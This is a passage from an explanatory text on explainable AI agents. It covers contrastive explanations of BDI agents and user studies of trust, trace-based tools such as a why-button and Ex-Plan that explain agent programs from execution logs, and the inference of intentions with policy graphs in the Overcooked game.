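A colleague who sees the coffee agent take out its own card may ask only why it didn't borrow hers, not why it wanted coffee or why it avoided the shop. In the literature on explanation, what happened is called the fact and the alternative she expected is called the foil. Winikoff extended the coffee algorithm in 2026 to answer questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?". The extension makes many answers much shorter, but it is less clear from his experiment whether it makes them better. The experiment also produced some evidence that a long explanation can be worse than none.

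### Using the alternative as a filter

To answer the colleague, the algorithm compares two routes up the goal tree, one from the action she saw and one from the action she expected. The agent chose between them at the node where the routes meet, and anything above that node would have been the same in both cases. The five rules therefore change as follows:

1. *Goals above the action.* The algorithm leaves out every goal that lies above both X and F.
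2. *Preconditions.* It keeps the preconditions of X and leaves out those of earlier actions.
3. *Conditions on the path.* It leaves out the condition of any node that lies above both X and F.
4. *Options ruled out.* It considers only the node where the routes meet and the nodes between there and X.
5. *Preferences.* It considers the same nodes as in rule 4.

The change to rule 2 relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as saying no more than the listener needs. If a user asks about X but not about the earlier actions, presumably those did not surprise her. That inference is reasonable for someone who has been watching, but a person who has just walked in may ask about the first thing she sees, and the algorithm will treat everything before it as understood.

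For the question "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the routes meet at the goal of getting a staff card, and the filter works like this:

| Factor in the full answer | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D: get kitchen coffee | No | The agent had this goal whichever card it used |
| B: has own card | Yes | It is a condition of the action in question |
| B: staff card available | No | Both cards satisfy it |
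| B: Ann not in office | No | It concerns the choice of coffee, higher up |
| V: colleague's card < own card | Yes | It concerns the choice between the cards |
| V: shop coffee < kitchen coffee | No | It concerns the choice of coffee, higher up |

The answer is reduced to "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's". Both factors affected the choice she asked about, because the agent would have borrowed a colleague's card if it had lacked its own or had the opposite preference.

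At a *sone* node, the filter also uses the order of the options. Suppose the agent tries the kitchen first, then Ann's office, then the shop, and ends up at the shop because there is no staff card and Ann is out. If a user asks why it went to the shop instead of Ann's office, the agent mentions Ann's absence but not the missing card, because the card only explains why it did not choose the kitchen.

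The filter removes much less when the routes meet high in the tree. If the colleague asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the two routes meet only at the top goal, and the rules keep all six factors. She would hear that Ann was out and that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, but neither explains why it avoided the shop. It avoided the shop because a staff card was available and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Rerunning the decision with one factor changed at a time, as Debrief did, could find these two factors.

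A false factor also stands out more in a short answer. If the program just took the first plan in its file, the preferences could be false. Two of the six factors in the full answer about the card would then be false, and one of the two in the contrastive answer.

### When the user does not name the alternative

People often ask "why did you do that?" with an alternative in mind that they don't mention. The algorithm then works out an answer for every foil the user might have meant and combines them:

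E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for all f in vf(X)

Here E(X/f) is the answer to "why X instead of f?" and vf(X) is the set of valid foils. An action is a valid foil if the agent didn't do it and if it and X could have been the first actions of different options at the same choice. The combined answer includes every factor that appears in the answer for at least one foil.

This caution can cancel the benefit. The staff card has three valid foils: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop already contains all six factors, so the combined answer is as long as the original. The method shortens the answer more for an action that comes late in a plan, because the algorithm can still drop the agent's earlier choices and the preconditions of earlier actions.

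Going to the kitchen, by contrast, is the second step of its plan, so it is not the first action of any option and has no valid foils. Read literally, the formula then returns nothing. A program would have to either give the full explanation for such a step or ask the user what she had expected.

### How much shorter the answers become

Every factor in a contrastive answer also appears in the full one, so the contrastive answer can't be longer. To measure how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five children per node. He based these limits on the pancake cook's tree, which has 22 nodes. For each action in each tree, a program generated a run that included the action and decided at random whether other options had been available, where the type of node allowed it. It then counted the factors in the full answer and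 in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

The longer the full answer was, the more the contrastive answer shortened it. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same size however long the full one became, because a full answer continues to the top of the tree, whereas a contrastive answer stops where the two routes meet. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

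This test applies only to questions that name a foil. It also counts every valid foil equally, while real users probably ask about some much more often than others. The test will underestimate the saving if users mostly ask about close alternatives, such as the other staff card, and overestimate it if they mostly ask about distant ones, such as the shop.

### Which answers people preferred

Winikoff then tested both kinds of explanation on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. He randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read about three actions by a pancake robot and three by a rescue drone. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations of each action side by side and said which they preferred. The table paraphrases the contrastive explanations.

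| Action | Factors in full answer | Contrastive answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | They are at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixes the batter by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on charge, heads for a charging station | 4 | It was not at the station | Full |
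| The drone hands supplies to a first responder | 7 | It is there with the supplies and hasn't delivered them yet | Neither |
| The drone heads for the depot to collect supplies | 7 | It has no supplies and isn't at the depot | Neither |

The four preferences are statistically clear, and each would remain so after a correction for six tests. The full explanation always appeared first on the screen, which could have favoured one of the two explanations, but position alone can't explain why the preferred explanation differed between scenarios.

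Winikoff suggests that people dislike a contrastive answer when they hadn't considered its foil, the alternative it compares the action with. In the robot's answer about the spatula, the foil is tossing the pancake in the air. Someone who wonders why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that factor. The drone's answer seems to have had the same problem. The drone had accepted a request to guide a first responder, so the obvious question is why it flew off to charge instead. The contrastive answer compares flying to the station with charging on the spot, so it leaves out the low battery. But anyone who reads that a robot is mixing batter by hand will think of a mixer. Only two of the six contrastive answers stated their foil, so participants had to guess it in the other four. Winikoff therefore recommends letting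 users name the alternative.

The cupboard result fits this account less well, since few people would expect a robot to shop for ingredients that are already in the house. But the full answer for the cupboard was repetitive, since it included not having collected the ingredients, not having collected everything, and wanting to collect everything.

When each participant rated only the kind of explanation they had received, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on quality or on whether the explanation had the right amount of detail.

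Neither the full nor the contrastive explanations contained a valuing. The contrastive answers consisted only of beliefs, and the full answers added goals, most of which were already clear from the descriptions. The experiment therefore left out the factor people liked most in the survey about SAM, which also makes up half of the contrastive answer about the staff card. Goals may also matter to some listeners. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) finds that people see purposes even in the behaviour of automated cars.

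### Trust, and the group that got no explanation

After the three scenarios for each system, participants answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how much they trusted it. The table gives the median scores.

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The full explanations have two medians for each system because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the comparison with contrastive explanations, the medians are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone. In the comparison with no explanation, they are 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone. Either way, the group with full explanations had the lowest median for both systems.

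People given contrastive answers trusted both systems significantly more than people given full answers (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). They were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the cupboard and mixing scenarios, and felt they understood its decision better in the mixing scenario. Winikoff ran 14 such tests, and only these five were significant. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so there is probably a real effect. But none of the five would pass a strict correction for 14 tests, so it is unsafe to rely on any one of them.

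Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010 for the spatula and 0.012 for the charging station). Winikoff describes this as full explanations reducing trust, which slightly overstates the result, because the significant differences were in belief that the system acted correctly. Median trust was also lower with full explanations, but not significantly.

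In those same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation, even though it left readers less confident than no explanation did. A designer who only asked people which explanation they preferred would have chosen the full one.

Winikoff speculates that an explanation can lower confidence by being too long or too complex, and cites the children's response to PAL's suggestions as a similar case. Another possible cause is that the explanations added little to the scenarios. Even participants without an explanation had read that the battery was low, that the first side of the pancake was ready, or that there was no mixer, and few of the actions were as puzzling as the kitchen robot's detour to the dishwasher. An experimenter could test this by telling participants only that the robot is mixing by hand, and mentioning the missing mixer only in the explanation.

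A full answer may also make people notice a fault in the agent's behaviour. The drone said it was going to charge partly because it had received no new requests, which could remind a reader that it was abandoning a request it had already accepted. Lower confidence would then be a sensible reaction to the drone's behaviour.

General trust in technology correlated with trust in the robot (ρ = 0.52) and the drone (ρ = 0.38), about as strongly as with trust in SAM. Here the general questions definitely came first, so the systems could not have influenced those answers.

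### Doubts about the method

Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104. He excluded 30 people for failing one or both attention checks, which is routine. The checks asked whether they agreed with obviously false statements, such as that autonomous systems should be made of cheese. He excluded another 27 because their answers about trust seemed inconsistent. Participants had rated their trust in one question after every scenario and in the six questions after every system. He converted both measures to a scale of ten and removed anyone whose two scores differed by two points or more on either system.

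The two measures cover different things. One of the six questions is whether the system does the task better than a novice, and someone can trust a robot to flip pancakes and still doubt that. A participant whose trust changed from one scenario to the next could also look inconsistent, and explanations may have had the most effect on such people. Removing a fifth of the remaining sample based on what the experiment measures could shift the results in either direction, and the paper doesn't give the results with these people included. The averages it reports imply that 34 people remained in the contrastive group and 35 in each of the others, so the groups lost similar numbers of people, but the kinds of people removed may have differed.

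Software chose the factors for each explanation, and a person put them into English. The full answers read like lists, and better prose might have made them more persuasive without removing any reasons. Two of them also contain a puzzling statement. The drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, yet its full explanation mentions a task of guiding the first responder. Whether the goal in the tree had a misleading name or someone made a mistake in the wording, a careful reader would have found the explanation odd.

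The most important limitation is that the robot and the drone behaved as they should, which is the only reason higher trust was the right response. The same kind of explanation could also raise trust in faulty systems. If a sensor error led the robot to flip a pancake that was still raw, the full explanation would include the belief that the first side was ready, and anyone looking at the pan could see the mistake. The contrastive answer, "I have a spatula", would be true but would not reveal the mistake. Nobody has tested whether people given contrastive answers notice fewer such faults in BDI agents.

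Researchers on automated driving have begun to include faults in their studies. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) describes an experiment with passengers that varied how specific a car's explanations were and how accurately it perceived its surroundings. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) studies explanations that contain errors and concludes that accuracy is critical to users' trust, reliance and satisfaction. A similar design would suit the pancake robot, with half the participants seeing it act on a false belief.

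### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

An experiment on driving comes closer to testing whether contrastive answers help. In it, 101 people looked at sequences of images of an automated car in traffic and read captions they were to imagine came from the car. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describes four groups. One read why the car did something, another why it did not do something else, a third what would happen if it acted in a certain way, and a fourth only what it was doing. All four groups then took a 30-question quiz on similar scenes. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, reports that the type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions.

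| Explanation | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The "why not" group scored highest on the whole quiz, but its lead over the "why" group was not significant. On the questions about who had broken a traffic rule, the "why not" group scored significantly higher than every other group. Yet the "why" group rated its explanations significantly higher than the "why not" group rated its own. Across all participants, the ratings did not correlate significantly with quiz scores.

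Omeiza's team uses "contrastive" differently from Winikoff, whose contrastive answers contain less than his full ones. The team wrote the captions from templates, and for a collision the "why not" template required more information than the "why" template. It included why the car was in the right, why it had not adjusted in time, and an emphatic statement of the traffic rule. Someone who has just read the rule will find it easier to say who broke it, so the better quiz results may come from the extra information, with the contrast adding little. A fairer test would give both groups the same facts, worded differently.

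Trust in automated cars mostly fell during the experiment, and the change did not differ significantly between the groups. The drop doesn't count against the explanations, because participants had just seen several near misses and collisions. All four groups also read some kind of caption, so the experiment can't show what people would have learned from the images alone.

Earlier driving research also found that people don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviews an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015), in which people drove most safely when the car told them both how it was acting and why, and least safely when it told them only how. According to *What Did My Car Say?*, they preferred to hear only why.

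The clearest example is *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), in which agents learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car on a motorway, for rewards that the researchers had set. One agent earned 8 for driving in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants had to work out which of two behaviours an agent prioritised, and each question had a correct answer because the researchers had chosen the rewards.

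Some participants saw a visual contrastive explanation, a video showing what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. Others saw a bar chart of the reward the agent expected from each behaviour, a third group saw both, and a control group watched the agent drive without any explanation. In this first study, with 115 people, the share of correct answers was 42 per cent with the video, 45 per cent with the chart, 64 per cent with both and 31 per cent in the control group. If every question had only two possible answers, guessing would give 50 per cent, so the video or the chart alone may have been of little use. The control group gave the highest average satisfaction rating, but the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

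In a second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, and the results were similar, at 40 per cent for the video, 48 for the chart and 63 for the combination. When they ranked the three, 57 per cent put the video first and 53 per cent put the combination last. One participant wrote that the combination was too confusing.

Winikoff cites this study as having the same outcome as his own, since in both cases people did not consistently prefer the more effective explanation. But Amitai and colleagues measured effectiveness by counting correct answers about the agent, while Winikoff asked people how much they trusted the system, how well they understood it and whether it had acted correctly, so his results show a difference between two kinds of opinion. The studies also had opposite results on length, with the longer explanation working better for the learned drivers and the shorter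 one earning more trust for the robot and the drone. Amitai and colleagues suggest showing information in stages and letting users control how much they see. A BDI agent could give the contrastive answer first and show the remaining factors when the user clicks for more.

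## Explaining robots and agent programs from a record of their execution

A BDI agent can show its remaining reasons on request only if it has kept them. Several research groups have built systems that explain a program's behavior from its execution trace.

### What a trace records

Programmers wanted records of a program's execution before users did. To find a mistake, a programmer usually stops the program at a chosen line and runs it forward from there. But to learn why the program did something, the programmer must trace the action back to its causes after the program has moved on. Ko and Myers therefore built a tool that recorded runs of Java programs, so that developers could ask why something had or hadn't appeared in the output. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues report in *The “Why did you do that?” Button* that developers found faults substantially faster with the tool, but that it did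 not suit runs of more than a few minutes.

A BDI agent needs a smaller record, because a program can rebuild the agent's state at any moment from the changes to its beliefs and goals. Recording can slow an agent down or, as with the firefighter who logged his own actions, change what it does. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, tested a recorder of belief and goal changes and found that agents passed and failed the same tests with and without it. The tests could still have missed small differences in timing if none of them depended on timing.

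The button that Koeman and colleagues built relies on a trace with entries for these events, among others:

- The agent gains or loses a belief, or gains a goal.
- It finds that the context condition of a plan holds.
- It lists the plans it could use.
- It selects one of them.
- It carries out an action.

The interpreter writes each trace entry as it takes the step that the entry records. Explanations based on a trace are therefore more likely to be faithful than those that someone writes separately or an algorithm infers from behaviour. Debrief had to rebuild the pilot's state and then rerun the decision to check that the rebuilt state was correct, whereas a full trace already contains the decision.

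Someone who has both the trace and the agent's plans can also conclude that every belief in the context condition of an adopted plan was necessary for adopting it. Those beliefs may not have been necessary for the action, since another plan could have led to the same action. For example, a robot that goes to the kitchen to fetch a cup might have gone there anyway to recharge.

### A button for asking why

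Several researchers and organisations, including an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, have called for robots to have a button that users can press to ask "why did you do that?". Koeman and colleagues built a prototype for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language, by adapting a debugging tool. Its answers follow fixed rules:

| Question | Answer from the trace |
|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this? | It had selected a plan that contains the action. |
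| Why did it select that plan? | The plan's context condition held, and the event that triggers the plan had occurred. |
| Why did it have this goal? | A plan contained it as a subgoal, or the agent started with it. |
| Why did it believe this? | It perceived it, a plan added it, or the agent started with it. |

An answer to a question about an action combines only the first two rows. The user can click on any reason in the answer to trace it further back. In one example, a robot lifts some rubble, and the user can click on its belief that it is at position (5, 5) to ask why it believes that. If the robot perceived its position, the chain of reasons ends there.

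Gwendolen agents can work on several intentions in turn, so the entry recorded just before an action may belong to an unrelated task. Koeman and colleagues therefore give every intention a number, and the program follows only entries with the same number as the action. These numbers would also help with interrupted plans like the firefighters', where a program could otherwise fail to identify which plan an action belonged to.

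Explanations from an earlier debugging tool by Winikoff also included the fact that the previous steps of the plan had succeeded. Koeman and colleagues left this out because they thought end users would not consider it part of an explanation. That is sensible for questions about what the agent did, but it would be a mistake for questions about what the agent didn't do, since a step may never have happened because an earlier one failed. The prototype does not answer such questions.

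There is little evidence that the button helps anyone. Koeman and colleagues applied it to a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on the wind and the acceptable level of risk. They showed the explanations to the program's developers, who said they would be useful to operators. No operators took part, and Koeman and colleagues describe the feedback as informal.

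### Finding where two versions of events differ

A user who clicks back through a chain of reasons has to go through the steps she already knows. A dialogue can skip those steps by comparing what she thinks happened with what the agent recorded. In one such method, which Davies and Esfandiari discuss as earlier work, two participants each have their own version of the run and reveal parts of it to each other until they find a difference.

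The method uses SimpleBDI, a very small language for BDI agents. Each of its plans has a condition, a set of changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. If several plans are usable, the agent takes the one with the highest priority, and chooses at random if two are tied. A dialogue about a Mars rover might go like this:

1. The person asks why the rover did not move from the waypoint to the place where it was to take a sample.
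2. The rover asks why it should have moved.
3. The person names the plan for moving and its conditions, which are that the rover is at the waypoint, has the goal of reaching the sampling place and believes the terrain is safe.
4. The rover accepts the first two conditions and denies the third, because from time 15 it no longer believed the terrain was safe.

The designers proved that every dialogue ends if the number of plans and conditions is finite. Each answer either closes the question or leads to earlier moments in the run, and the participants cannot go back beyond its start. They also proved that if the two versions contain different actions at some moment, there is a dialogue that ends at the cause of the difference. The cause will be a plan that only one participant knows about, a different priority between two plans, or a different perception.

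The second result shows that a successful dialogue exists, but not that every dialogue will succeed. Participants can get sidetracked by questioning points they agree on. The designers therefore propose that participants question only what they dispute, and do so whenever the rules allow. They also give an upper limit of g^(T × k) moves, for g conditions per plan, T moments and k plans. They call this limit polynomial, but it is polynomial only in g. With two conditions, ten moments and five plans, it is 2^50, or more than a million billion moves. Real dialogues should be far shorter, though the limit does not guarantee it.

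In another example, a robot inspects the barrels in a nuclear waste store when the person expected it to inspect the walls. The dialogue reveals that she thought the wall inspection had priority, whereas the program gives the two tasks equal priority. The dialogue is useful here because the program picked between the tasks at random, so no belief or goal of the robot would have explained the choice.

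In these examples, a second program with a complete version of the run played the person. A real user seldom has such a version and may not know the robot's plans. The proofs also assume that both participants apply the plans without error, so they do not cover someone who knows a plan but forgets to apply it. The designers chose the published dialogues from a large number because they made intuitive sense, and said that many of the others contained digressions that people would find redundant. Nobody has tested the method with users.

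### One log for developers, designers and users

Even if a person and an agent agree on what happened, the agent's log entries may mean nothing to her. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes producing three accounts of the same run from one log, each for a different reader. In its example, a domestic robot brings its owner beer, subject to a daily limit set by the Department of Health, and one day it refuses.

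| Reader | What the account of the refusal contains |
|---|---|
| Developer | The number of the reasoning cycle, the incoming message, the plans considered with their conditions, the plan selected, and each step as it finishes |
| Designer | The robot adopted the goal of getting the owner a beer, found no usable plan, formed an intention to handle the failure and sent the owner a message |
| User | The robot received a request, found that the daily limit ruled it out and refused |

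At each level, one function determines which events explain which others. A second function, b, links each event in the upper accounts to the events it came from in the account below. For example, a new intention in the designer's account comes from two events in the developer's account, the selection of a plan and the creation of the intention.

Yan and colleagues require the levels to be consistent. Let ρ(e) be the set of events that explain e. If e′ is in ρ(e) in an upper account, then every event in b(e′) must help explain every event in b(e). Their published functions break this rule. The designer's function explains an action by the new intention, so the developer's function should include the selection of the plan in its explanation. Instead, it explains the action only by the creation of its goal. Both explanations are true, but they give a designer and a developer different reasons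 for the same action. Yan and colleagues call the developer's function a simple example that others could improve.

The robot's code shows why a user's account can need checking against the lower-level accounts. The limit is ten beers a day, but the robot refuses only if the number already drunk is *greater than* ten, so it brings an eleventh. At the next request, it tells its owner that it may not give him more than ten. The user's account would correctly attribute the refusal to the daily limit, but would not show that the robot had already broken that limit. The developer's account would contain a new belief for each beer drunk, so a developer could count eleven.

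The prototype produces only the accounts for developers and designers. To produce the user's account, someone would have to specify by hand which events matter to users, which events cause others, and how to derive each one from the designer's account. In the example, "refused because of the daily limit" is derived from the use of a plan called *too_much_beer*, so the account would be only as accurate as that name, as with the goals in the virtual job applicant's tree. The framework cannot explain why an agent did not do something, and Yan and colleagues had not yet tested it with users.

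### Why the robot ordered beer instead of fetching one

Davies and Esfandiari use a version of the same robot to demonstrate Ex-Plan, which does answer questions with a foil. The owner asks for a beer, and the robot goes to the fridge and then orders five from the supermarket. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Five of the robot's plans have the same trigger, that the owner should have a beer. They are listed here in file order, with short names added.

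| Plan | Context condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| *Fetch* | It has no beer, beer is available in the fridge, and it is at the fridge | Opens the fridge, takes a beer, and pursues the goal again |
| *Approach* | It is not at the fridge | Moves towards the fridge, and pursues the goal again |
| *Order* | It is at the fridge, and no beer is available there | Orders five beers |
| *Carry* | It has a beer and is not with the owner | Moves towards the owner, and pursues the goal again |
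| *Deliver* | It has a beer and is with the owner | Hands over the beer |

Ex-Plan finds the explanation in four steps:

1. *The plan that ran.* Starting from the action, it looks back through the trace for the plan that produced it. This is *order*.
2. *The plan that would have produced the foil.* It searches all the plans for one that includes getting a beer. Only *fetch* does.
3. *The conditions that differ.* It takes the conditions of *fetch*, including the trigger, and removes those that *order* also has.
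4. *The event that blocked the foil.* For each remaining condition, it finds the last event before the selection of *order* that made the condition false.

In symbols, step 3 computes Δ = Pre(π_F) \ Pre(π_R), where π_F is the foil plan, π_R is the plan that ran, and Pre is the set of a plan's trigger and conditions:

- Pre(*fetch*) = {goal, not has(beer), available(beer, fridge), at(fridge)}
- Pre(*order*) = {goal, at(fridge), not available(beer, fridge)}
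- Δ = {not has(beer), available(beer, fridge)}

Davies and Esfandiari give only available(beer, fridge) as the result, but *order* has no condition about whether the robot already has a beer, so "not has(beer)" belongs in Δ too. The omission doesn't affect the explanation in this run, because the robot had no beer, so "not has(beer)" was true and step 4 finds no event that made it false. The condition available(beer, fridge) became false in cycle 8, when the robot reached the fridge and stopped believing that there was beer in it. Ex-Plan returns that event, the selection of *order* and the order itself.

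The missing condition would matter if the robot had just taken the last beer. It is then at an empty fridge with a beer in its hand, so *order* and *carry* are both usable. If the platform takes the first usable plan in the file, which is the default in Gwendolen, the robot orders five more instead of delivering the one it has. If the owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one, the full set Δ leads to two events, that the robot took a beer and that the fridge became empty. From the first, he would learn that the robot already has his beer. With the shorter Δ, he would learn only that the fridge became empty.

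Winikoff's contrastive algorithm would give the same belief in answer to the original question, that no beer was available. Ex-Plan also shows when the belief changed, which a user could compare with what she saw. She might remember, for instance, that someone took the last bottle while the robot was on its way.

Davies and Esfandiari tried Ex-Plan on three scripted scenarios: the beer robot, a cleaning robot that skipped a crowded dining room, and a car that turned left to avoid traffic on its usual route. The method found a sensible blocking event each time. In all three scenarios, the foil was impossible when the agent made its choice, which is the case the method was designed for. They did not ask anyone to read the explanations.

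### How an accurate trace can still mislead

A trace shows which beliefs the agent held, which plans it selected and in what order. A user can still misunderstand what happened for several reasons.

Some causes of an agent's actions are never logged. In Jason, a programmer can define a belief by a rule, so that it becomes true or false without generating an event. The beer robot's belief that its owner has drunk too much is defined this way. If he asks why the robot refused to fetch a beer, Ex-Plan cannot find an event for that condition unless someone changes the platform to log it, as Davies and Esfandiari recommend. Causes outside the agent are harder to capture. When Yan and colleagues deleted the robot's instruction to open the fridge, their tool correctly reported that the robot had failed to get a beer. It could not report that the door was closed, because it logs only the agent.

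As with the firefighter's rules, the order of the plans in the file can decide an action. Suppose the robot reaches its owner with a beer. It is no longer at the fridge, so *approach* and *deliver* are both usable. *Approach* comes first in the file, so a platform that takes the first usable plan would send the robot back to the fridge with the beer. This did not happen in the published run because the fridge was empty. If the owner asks why the robot went to the fridge instead of delivering his beer, Δ contains two conditions, having a beer and being with the owner. Both are true, so Ex-Plan has nothing to report, even though the robot went to the fridge because *approach* comes first in the file. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that the trace would have to record why the platform chose one usable plan over another. The why-button's trace already lists all the usable plans at each choice,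 so a designer could have the button mention the alternatives.

When several plans could have produced the foil, Ex-Plan picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan that ran. One way to measure this is to divide the number of conditions the two plans share by the number of distinct conditions across both. For example, the robot might also be able to get beer from the cellar. The fridge plan shares two of five conditions with *order* (the trigger and being at the fridge), so it scores 0.4. A cellar plan with the corresponding conditions shares only the trigger, one of six, and scores about 0.17. Ex-Plan would therefore explain that the fridge was empty, although the owner may have been thinking of the full crate in the cellar. It could avoid this mistake by showing him both plans and asking which he meant.

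A trace also records false beliefs, like the one from the laundry robot's broken rain sensor. In another of Yan and colleagues' tests, the programmer forgot to update the robot's belief about the fridge after a delivery, so the robot kept ordering beer it already had. The log showed that it had chosen the plan for an empty fridge. An owner who heard this while looking at a full fridge could tell that the robot's belief was false. If a false belief came from a sensor, the why-button could trace it back to perception but no further, because the log records only what the robot perceived.

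Even if every entry in the trace is true, someone has to decide how far back an explanation should go. The blocking event for the car's right turn was the removal of its belief that it should turn right. An explanation that stopped there would be "I turned left because I was no longer going to turn right". The useful reason, heavy traffic, is one step earlier. Ex-Plan can include that step only if the trace links the change in belief to the plan that caused it.

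The last step is to put the entries into English. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary with a phrase for each of the program's terms, so that *state(X)* becomes "the robot is in state X". A programmer writes a new dictionary for each application. Like the paraphrases of the virtual doctor's rules, it can become wrong if someone later changes what a term means in the program. The wording can also suggest more than the trace contains. In *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023) wrote their sentences for designers in the first person, as if the agent were describing its experiences. When an intention fails, the agent reports that it "gave up" a desire. The 2025 version states only that the goal failed, which is all the log contains.

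## Reading goals and intentions into agents not built with them

The beer robot's log contains goals because a programmer gave the robot goals. A neural network trained by trial and error has no such entries, and neither does a language model, yet people say that a self-driving car wants to change lanes or that a chatbot is trying to book a flight. The intentional stance allows these descriptions as long as they predict what the system does. Since nobody can look up the reasons in a log, researchers either infer them from behaviour or take them from text the system produces.

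### Turning behaviour into a graph

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, infer intentions without access to an agent's program, training or rewards. Their test case is Overcooked, a simple game in which two agents share a kitchen. An agent puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, fills a dish and delivers it to a service counter. The method has five steps:

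1. *Record the agent.* The researchers watched 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each.
2. *Describe each moment.* A few readable statements say what the agent is holding, how far each pot has got and which move leads to the nearest onion, dish or counter. Moments with the same description count as one state.
3. *Count what follows.* For each state s, the program works out how often the agent took action a and ended up in state s′. These frequencies, P(s′, a | s), label the arrows between the states. The result is a policy graph.
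4. *Propose desires.* A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire there. For delivering soup, S_d contains the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the counter, and a_d is "interact".
5. *Compute intentions.* For every state, the program calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire.

The desires are a person's guesses, which the graph then tests. If an agent often reaches S_d and never performs a_d, the guess was wrong, and this happened with several of the agents. In symbols, the intention to fulfil d from state s is

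I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way.

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose each round has four steps and starts with the agent beside a finished pot, holding an empty dish. If the agent does anything other than the listed step, it wanders off and delivers nothing that round.

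| State | Next step | Intention to deliver | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the pot with a dish | Fills the dish (60%) | 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.43 | 25% |
| Carrying soup | Reaches the counter (80%) | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 15% |
| At the counter with soup | Delivers it (90%) | 0.9 | 12% |
| Anything else | No delivery | 0 | 48% |

A user then chooses a commitment threshold C, and the method attributes an intention only in states where I_d(s) is above it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure *interpretability* as the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention, and *reliability* as the average probability, over that time, that it fulfils the intention. Lowering C improves the first measure and worsens the second:

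| Threshold C | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 62% |

This intention is a forecast, not a commitment like a BDI agent's, and the formula sets no time limit on it. An agent that keeps delivering soup will eventually deliver another one from almost any state, so its intention to deliver should be close to 1 all the time. The program avoids this because it stops following a path once the path's contribution falls below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. If each step has four equally likely continuations, which is about the uncertainty the researchers measured for the trained agents in the smallest kitchen, a path drops below the cutoff after seven steps. In practice, "the agent intends to deliver soup" therefore means that it will probably do so within a few steps, and how many depends on a cutoff chosen to limit the computation.

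### How often the graph had an answer

The best result came from a kitchen in which each agent could reach only part of the equipment. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent next to the pots had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 91 per cent. Its partner could reach neither the pots nor the service counter, so none of its behaviour could be explained by the proposed desires, which covered only cooking and delivering. Explaining it would require adding a desire such as passing an onion across the worktop. In the smallest kitchen, interpretability was only about 15 per cent for the agents that specialised in delivering soup.

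An agent that chose its actions at random also scored high on reliability, because in a few positions random moves soon fulfil a desire. The agent was in those positions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. High reliability is therefore evidence of purpose only if interpretability is also high.

The reliability figure also comes from the graph, not from new games. If a description groups together situations in which the agent behaves differently, the graph's forecasts can be wrong even though its reliability looks good. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could detect this by letting a copy of the agent play with actions chosen from the graph. One agent averaged 108 points, and the copy based on the simplest description scored about 108 fewer, so apparently nothing. Copies based on two richer descriptions did as well as the original, yet interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the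 descriptions. A more direct check would be to play new games and count how often the agent fulfils the intentions that the graph attributes to it.

The method was most informative when it could not attribute an intention to the agent. In one game, this happened between steps 200 and 280. The researchers found that both pots were full of soup and the agent was waiting for a dish, while its partner kept putting onions on the worktop instead. Later the agent stood beside the service counter with soup in its hands and kept trying to pick up an onion, in a state that had never occurred in the recorded games. A developer could use both findings to improve the training.

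### The same method applied to a car

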